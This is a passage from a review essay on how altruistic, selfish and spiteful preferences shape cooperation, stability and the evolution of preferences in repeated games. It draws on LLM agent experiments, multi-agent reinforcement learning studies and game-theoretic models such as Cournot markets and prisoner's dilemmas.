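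The implied r falls to zero near the end of the game. Yao and colleagues model this decline by making r proportional to the number of rounds left, but in a ten-round game their rule allows an r of at most 0.6 in round 5, when the fitted value was 1. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) also reports a shift towards defection near the end of repeated games, in experiments that included a three-player public goods game.

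The information in the prompt also affected how steady play was. When Yao and colleagues left out the time horizon, play became unstable. With more than two agents, cooperation broke down if each agent saw only the total quantity, even though an agent needs no more than that to work out its own profit.

### Can a few committed cooperators delay defection?

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open-weight models in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the opening one. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were on average 49 percentage points less likely to cooperate after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary instruction-following model, was 28 points more likely to cooperate after a betrayal, which makes it easy to exploit.

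The researchers also formed groups of five copies of one model, which played in pairs for ten rounds at a time. In some groups, two of the five were instructed to stay cooperative and not retaliate, while the other three had no persona. Among reasoning models, those three cooperated more and took longer to defect than agents in groups without committed cooperators. The instruction-following models showed the opposite effect overall.

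This is evidence that giving some agents a social instruction can make others cooperate for longer. But the comparison is with agents that have no persona, not with selfish ones. A reasoning model also kept cooperating for longer when its prompt included a reminder with no social content, that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total over the game. That reminder gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

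### How much of this is evidence about stability?

| Experiment | Did play settle? | Did anything disturb it? | Did a selfish version of the same model play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Not tested | No | By persona, often with the reverse effect |
| Ou and colleagues | Not tested | No | By persona |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, by design | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Moral agents' prices varied least | No | By fine-tuning |
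| Yao and colleagues | Yes, until near the end | One forced betrayal | By prompt, with no betrayal test |
| Jung and colleagues | Cooperation often broke down | Betrayals by fixed-rule opponents | No |

All six experiments show that the model, its instructions or its training can change how much agents cooperate. Only the last three provide much evidence about stability, and none of those three exposes selfish and altruistic versions of one model to the same disturbance. None of the six gives its agents a lasting preference for others to do badly, so these experiments don't show what effect spite has.

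There is also a theoretical reason to expect even selfish agents to settle into steady play. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents that update their beliefs about opponents and learn to best-reply will eventually play a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. But repeated games can have both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria, so this result doesn't determine how well off the agents will be.

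*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing* (2025) examines regret among identical agents in a repeated routing game. It varies how the prompt describes past play, such as whether the prompt lists other agents' actions and whether it reports payoffs or regrets. It does not vary how much the agents care about one another.

In the Cournot game above, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome that is better for the players has more material regret. When the two Gemini firms both produced 3.75, each earned 28.1 per round with a regret of 3.5, while selfish firms at equilibrium each earn 25 with no regret.

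## What happens when altruistic, selfish and spiteful agents meet?

In most of the groups so far, all agents had the same altruism weight r. When the weights differ, how a preference affects the agent that holds it depends on the other players. In the opening prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player always defects, and an altruist with r above 1/4 responds by cooperating. Play settles at this outcome and returns to it after a small disturbance, and neither player has any modified regret. Moderate altruists reach the same lopsided outcome with each other, but here the selfish player is always the one who gets 5 and the altruist the one who gets 0.

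### Altruists facing a selfish learner

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) paired a selfish learner with five learners that had moral rewards. All used Q-learning, which continually updates an estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each situation. The utilitarian agent's reward was the total payoff, which corresponds to r = 1. A rule-following agent lost points for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and a kind agent gained points whenever it cooperated. An equality agent gained more points the closer the two payoffs were, and a fifth agent gave equal weight to kindness and equality.

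Each pair played 100 runs of 10,000 rounds. All the moral agents except the equality agent learned to cooperate with everyone. The table shows how those four fared against the selfish learner, with T, R, P and S defined as before.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Both cooperated | Selfish learner defected on a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (a form of Chicken) | 5, 4, 1, 2 | Over 40% | 56–57% |
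| Stag hunt | 4, 5, 2, 1 | Over 55% | Up to 43% |

Incentives alone explain only the first row. A selfish player whose partner always cooperates does best by always defecting in the volunteer's dilemma and always cooperating in the stag hunt. Many of the selfish learners had therefore settled on a strategy that wasn't their best reply, and in the volunteer's dilemma their mistakes benefited their altruistic partners.

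In the prisoner's dilemma, the equality agent protected itself against the selfish learner, and both defected in every run. But two equality agents also ended in mutual defection half the time, because equal low payoffs satisfy their objective as well as equal high ones. With longer training, they slowly moved to cooperation. An agent that gave equality and kindness the same weight had no protection.

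### How spite can earn more than selfishness

In the Cournot market used earlier, the profit on each unit is 10 minus total output. When there are two firms, a firm with weight r produces 5 − ((1 + r)/2) × its rival's output. The table shows the first firm's equilibrium profit for different pairs.

| First firm | Spiteful rival (r = −0.5) | Selfish rival | Altruistic rival (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
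| Spiteful (r = −0.5) | 8.0 | 12.2 | 17.8 |
| Selfish | 8.2 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Altruistic (r = 0.5) | 5.9 | 8.0 | 12.2 |

Against a selfish rival, the spiteful firm earns 12.2 and the rival earns 8.2. The spiteful firm also earns more than the 11.1 it would have earned by being selfish, even though a selfish firm aims only at profit.

Spite commits a firm to a high output. The firms' outputs are substitutes, so each wants to produce less when the other produces more. A selfish firm would like its rival to believe that it will produce 5, because the rival would then cut back to 2.5 and the firm would earn 12.5. But a selfish firm's claim that it will produce 5 isn't credible, since its best reply to 2.5 is 3.75. A firm with r = −1 prefers to produce 5 whatever its rival does, so play settles as soon as the rival adapts. No other r would earn the firm more against a selfish rival, but the two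 firms' combined profit falls from 22.2 to 18.75.

Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, compare selfish players in symmetric games with players who care about both their own payoff and its ratio to the average payoff. They prove that, under certain conditions, the players who care about relative payoff earn higher material payoffs than the selfish players. If choices are substitutes, these conditions include that each player's action always affects the others in the same direction and that the selfish game has only one equilibrium.

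The result also covers complements, where each player wants to do more when the other does. Suppose a selfish player chooses a, its rival chooses b, and the rival earns less. Since a is the selfish player's best reply to b, complementarity makes a an even better choice against a. The rival could therefore raise its own payoff and close the gap by copying the selfish player. A rival that cares about relative payoff would do so, so it can't earn less at an equilibrium. Hehenkamp, in *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games*, finds that the advantage extends beyond both kinds of game.

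A spiteful player can, though, earn more than its rival but less than it would by being selfish. Suppose two players choose efforts, and each receives its own effort × (10 − own effort + half the other's effort), so the efforts are complements. A spiteful player with r = −0.5 earns 43.1 against a selfish partner's 41.6, but it would earn 44.4 if both players were selfish.

### Why the advantage disappears when everyone is spiteful

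Two firms with r = −0.5 earn only 8.0 each. Spite helped a firm against a selfish rival because that rival cut its output in response, and a spiteful rival cuts its output much less. A firm facing a spiteful rival would even earn slightly more, 8.2, by being selfish.

The problem is starker in a game that Koçkesen and colleagues use to show the limits of their theorem. Two doves get 10 each, two hawks get 1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 15 and the dove gets 5. The selfish game has more than one equilibrium, and a player who cares mildly about relative payoff can end up as the dove. But a player with r below −2/7 plays hawk whatever the other does. A selfish partner then does best by playing dove, which gives the spiteful player 15, but two such spiteful players get only 1 each.

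The same conflict arises between company owners. Koçkesen and colleagues show that if one owner in a Cournot market can choose its manager's objective and the rival can see the choice, the owner always puts some weight on relative profit. If both owners in the example above can choose their manager's r, both choose −1/3. Each firm then produces 3.75 and earns 9.4, compared with 11.1 if both managers were selfish.

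### Preferences that evolve

Natural selection or imitation can have the same effect as an owner deliberately choosing a manager's preferences. In models of preference evolution, agents act on their own preferences, while their material payoffs determine how fast those preferences spread. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) traces this "indirect evolutionary approach" to work by Güth and Yaari in 1992.

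Suppose firms in a large population meet in random pairs, and each firm can see its rival's r. If nearly all are selfish, a newcomer with r = −0.5 earns 12.2 while the residents earn 11.1, so spite spreads. If nearly all have r = −0.5, selfish newcomers earn more than the residents. Evolution settles at r = −1/3, where newcomers with a different r earn less than the residents. A selfish newcomer, for example, earns 9.0 while the residents earn 9.4. Every firm is then worse off than in a selfish population, where each earns 11.1.

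In the effort game, the same calculation favours altruism. An altruist works harder, its partner responds by working harder too, and both benefit. If each player receives own action × (10 − own action + k × other's action), the stable weight is

r = k/(2 − k).

In the Cournot market, k = −1. In the effort game, k = 0.5 and r = 1/3. Each player in the effort game then earns 46.9, compared with 44.4 under selfishness and a maximum of 50.

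In a prisoner's dilemma, altruism needs another kind of protection, because selfish newcomers can invade a population with r = 1. Salahshour and Couzin simulated players who could see one another's level of altruism and inherited their own with occasional mutations. With T = 5, selfish populations did not last and cooperation evolved when R was above 4. If P = 1 and S = 0, as in the opening dilemma, fear also exceeds greed when R is above 4, so moderate altruists become conditional cooperators.

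At R = 4.5, for example, two players with r = 0.2 can earn 4.5 each by cooperating, while a selfish newcomer earns 1 against them because they defect. Unconditional altruists do just as well among these players and can increase by chance, which gives selfish players someone to exploit again. Several types coexisted in the simulations. Salahshour and Couzin allowed only selfish and altruistic weights, so they did not test whether spite could spread.

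Altruism can also survive if altruists tend to meet one another. Suppose each player meets its own type in a fraction a of its encounters and meets players at random in the rest. In the opening dilemma, a rare altruist with r = 1 earns 3a on average and the selfish residents earn 1, so altruism can spread if a is above 1/3. A rare selfish player among altruists earns 5 − 4a on average and the residents earn 3, so altruists can keep it out if a is above 1/2. *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure* (2026) finds that the evolution of a desire to conform can depend on whether people in similar circumstances meet, as well as on whether people with similar preferences do.

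### Hidden preferences and fixed habits

Spite loses its commitment value if rivals can't see it. A selfish firm that expects a selfish rival produces 3.33. If the rival secretly has r = −0.5, it produces 4.17 and earns 10.4, less than the 11.1 each firm earns in a selfish pair. Hidden spite therefore dies out in a large population that meets in random pairs. But learners don't have to see each other's preferences. If the same two firms meet repeatedly, the selfish one can adapt to its rival's output, and play reaches the same equilibrium as if r were visible.

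*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* applies the idea of visible commitment to AI systems with moral preferences. These systems become more or less common through people's decisions to adopt them rather than through reproduction, while people's own preferences also evolve.

Even when players can see each other's preferences, those preferences may not last. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, adds players that always take one fixed action. In the population of firms with r = −1/3, a newcomer that always produces 3.75 earns the same 9.4 as everyone else, so firms like it can spread by chance. Once most firms have a fixed output, spite no longer influences what rivals produce. A newcomer that produces 3.13 then earns 9.8, and the spiteful outcome can break down.

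A "secret handshake" could also threaten the spiteful outcome. Mutants could produce 3.75 against residents but only 2.5 against each other, earning 12.5 when they meet. The paper cites a proof by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya that only efficient behaviour is stable if every possible preference can arise and others can see it, which would rule out the spiteful outcome.

The paper's own contribution is to add a penalty for complexity, because working out a best reply to each opponent takes more effort than repeating one action. In a single game, even a tiny penalty makes playing the selfish equilibrium action against everyone the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

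The result changes when agents play several different games. A player that relies on habits has to store a separate action for each game, while one that best-replies can use the same r in all of them. In simulations with two games, a large enough payoff penalty for each stored number led populations to agents with a single, usually nonzero r. When players' actions harmed each other in most games, the agents became spiteful and their total payoff was nearly the lowest possible. Penalizing complexity also prevents the secret handshake, because recognizing fellow mutants takes extra effort.

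This explains how altruism or spite could last, but the paper concedes that the required costs may look unrealistically large. It also suggests that reinforcement learners trained together might develop such preferences, since training often favours simple strategies. It doesn't test this on trained agents.

### A fairer learning rule can displace a selfish one

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) let the learning rule itself evolve. Players in a repeated game respond to the previous round, with a separate probability of cooperating after each of its four possible outcomes. Occasionally, a player considers a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner adopts the new strategy if it raises the learner's own payoff.

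The alternative rule, fairness-mediated team learning, switches between two goals, so no fixed r describes it. The learner mostly adopts changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart.

In the main example, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2. Two selfish learners starting from random strategies reached mutual cooperation in about 6% of 100,000 runs, and most other runs ended in mutual defection. When just one of the two learners used the fairer rule, most pairs cooperated.

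The fairer learner can lead a selfish partner out of mutual defection. Both receive equal payoffs when they defect, so the learner tries to raise the total and starts to cooperate occasionally. If its partner takes advantage, their payoffs become unequal and the learner prioritises fairness, which favours cooperating only with a partner that cooperates. If the learner becomes more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects, the partner gains more than 1 in the next round for each 1 it gives up by cooperating. Even a selfish partner then has a reason to cooperate.

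A learner that cares only about the total payoff cooperates unconditionally, and its selfish partner defects. A learner that cares only about fairness gets equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness does about as well as selfishness alone.

McAvoy and colleagues compared average payoffs after different numbers of learning steps to see which rule would spread. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning wins, because cooperating early lowers the fairer learner's payoff. With somewhat more, whichever rule is already common prevents the other from spreading. After about 60 steps, the fairer rule takes over even if only one learner in a thousand uses it at first. Selfish learning is therefore unstable only if payoffs are compared after many steps.

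The fairer rule also displaced selfish learning in repeated stag hunts, although pairs using it could still get stuck at the worse equilibrium. Selfish learning survived in games where selfish pairs already achieved the highest total payoff but divided it unequally. Selection depends on each rule's average payoff, so dividing the same total more fairly gives no advantage. The study tests selfish learning against one main rival, and a third rule might displace both.

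Selfish learning also doesn't always lead to defection. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, varied learning rates led selfish learners to a generous form of tit-for-tat that forgives some defections, which gave them payoffs close to the best possible.

People seem to use something like the fairer rule. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer without knowing it was one. Participants earned the most money by cooperating fully, whether the program was generous or extortionate, but full cooperation with the extortionate program led to very unequal payoffs. Cooperation started at about 31%, then rose to 85% against the generous program and ended at 33% against the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when participants knew they were playing a computer.

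### Mixed populations of deep learners

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. All agents in some populations had the same target angle for dividing rewards, while the angles in the rest varied around a mean. In the table, an equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same amount.

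| Population | HarvestPatch: total return | Equality | Cleanup: total return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

When every agent was at 90°, most worked for the others and a few collected the rewards. The mixed populations with a mean of 75° shared the rewards much more equally and earned over three times as much in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps agents learn more general behaviour.

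However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. No uniform population had an angle of 75°, so milder altruism might explain the improvement. The only mean that uniform and mixed populations shared was 45°, where both kinds failed in Cleanup and the difference between them in HarvestPatch was small compared with the variation between runs. Among mixed populations with high means, a wider spread of angles came with slightly higher median returns in HarvestPatch, but there was no clear effect in Cleanup. The spread was also modest, with standard deviations of 5.6° to 11.3°, and no agent was spiteful.

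Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) studied agents with much sharper differences in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*. Sixteen agents repeatedly chose partners for a prisoner's dilemma after seeing everyone's last move. The nine types were selfish agents, four moral types from the earlier study and four hostile types. One hostile type wanted a low total payoff, another wanted unequal payoffs, and the other two wanted to defect, either on everyone or on cooperators. None of them is spiteful in the sense of a negative r, because an agent with a negative r also values its own payoff. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

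Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, when utilitarian or kind agents formed the majority. Ten of the sixteen agents in these populations were of types that learned to cooperate almost always, so the high rate is not evidence that the majority led many others to cooperate. Selfish agents mostly kept defecting. Late in training, they cooperated about 10% of the time among a utilitarian majority but about 40% among a majority of equality agents, possibly because equality agents try to match their partners, so a selfish agent gains more from having cooperated in its last game.

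Choosing partners didn't reliably protect altruists. Rule-following agents lost points only for defecting on cooperators, so they learned to choose partners that always defected, with whom they could never break the rule. Those partners exploited them, and the rule-followers had the lowest material payoffs of any type. In general, selfish and hostile agents earned more than moral ones.

### Gifts that depend on the partner

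Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, designed an agent that is generous only to helpful partners. The agent, called LASE, gives away part of its reward and learns to raise what it has left plus any gifts it receives. With n agents, the share that it gives to partner j is

(value of what happened − expected value given j's likely actions) / [(n − 1) × (value at j's best action − value at j's worst action)].

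The values are the agent's own estimates of its future reward, with everyone else's actions held fixed. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing. A partner therefore receives more when its action turns out better for the agent than the agent expected.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, two LASE agents each cooperated with a probability of about 0.93, while two selfish learners defected. Kong and colleagues then had three selfish learners play Cleanup with either one LASE agent or one agent that maximized the group's total reward. Both raised the group's total to a similar level, whereas four selfish learners earned almost nothing. The agent that maximized group reward did all the cleaning and earned nothing itself. The LASE agent's gifts led one selfish learner to clean, so the LASE agent could pick apples too.

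LASE also gave more to a partner that always cleaned than to one that never did. But the formula rewards partners for helping more than the agent predicted, so if its predictions were perfect, even a partner that always cleaned would receive nothing. Imperfect predictions may be part of why the agent stays generous. Kong and colleagues didn't test how LASE fares against a partner trained to exploit its gifts, or whether selfish learners would spread in a population of LASE agents.
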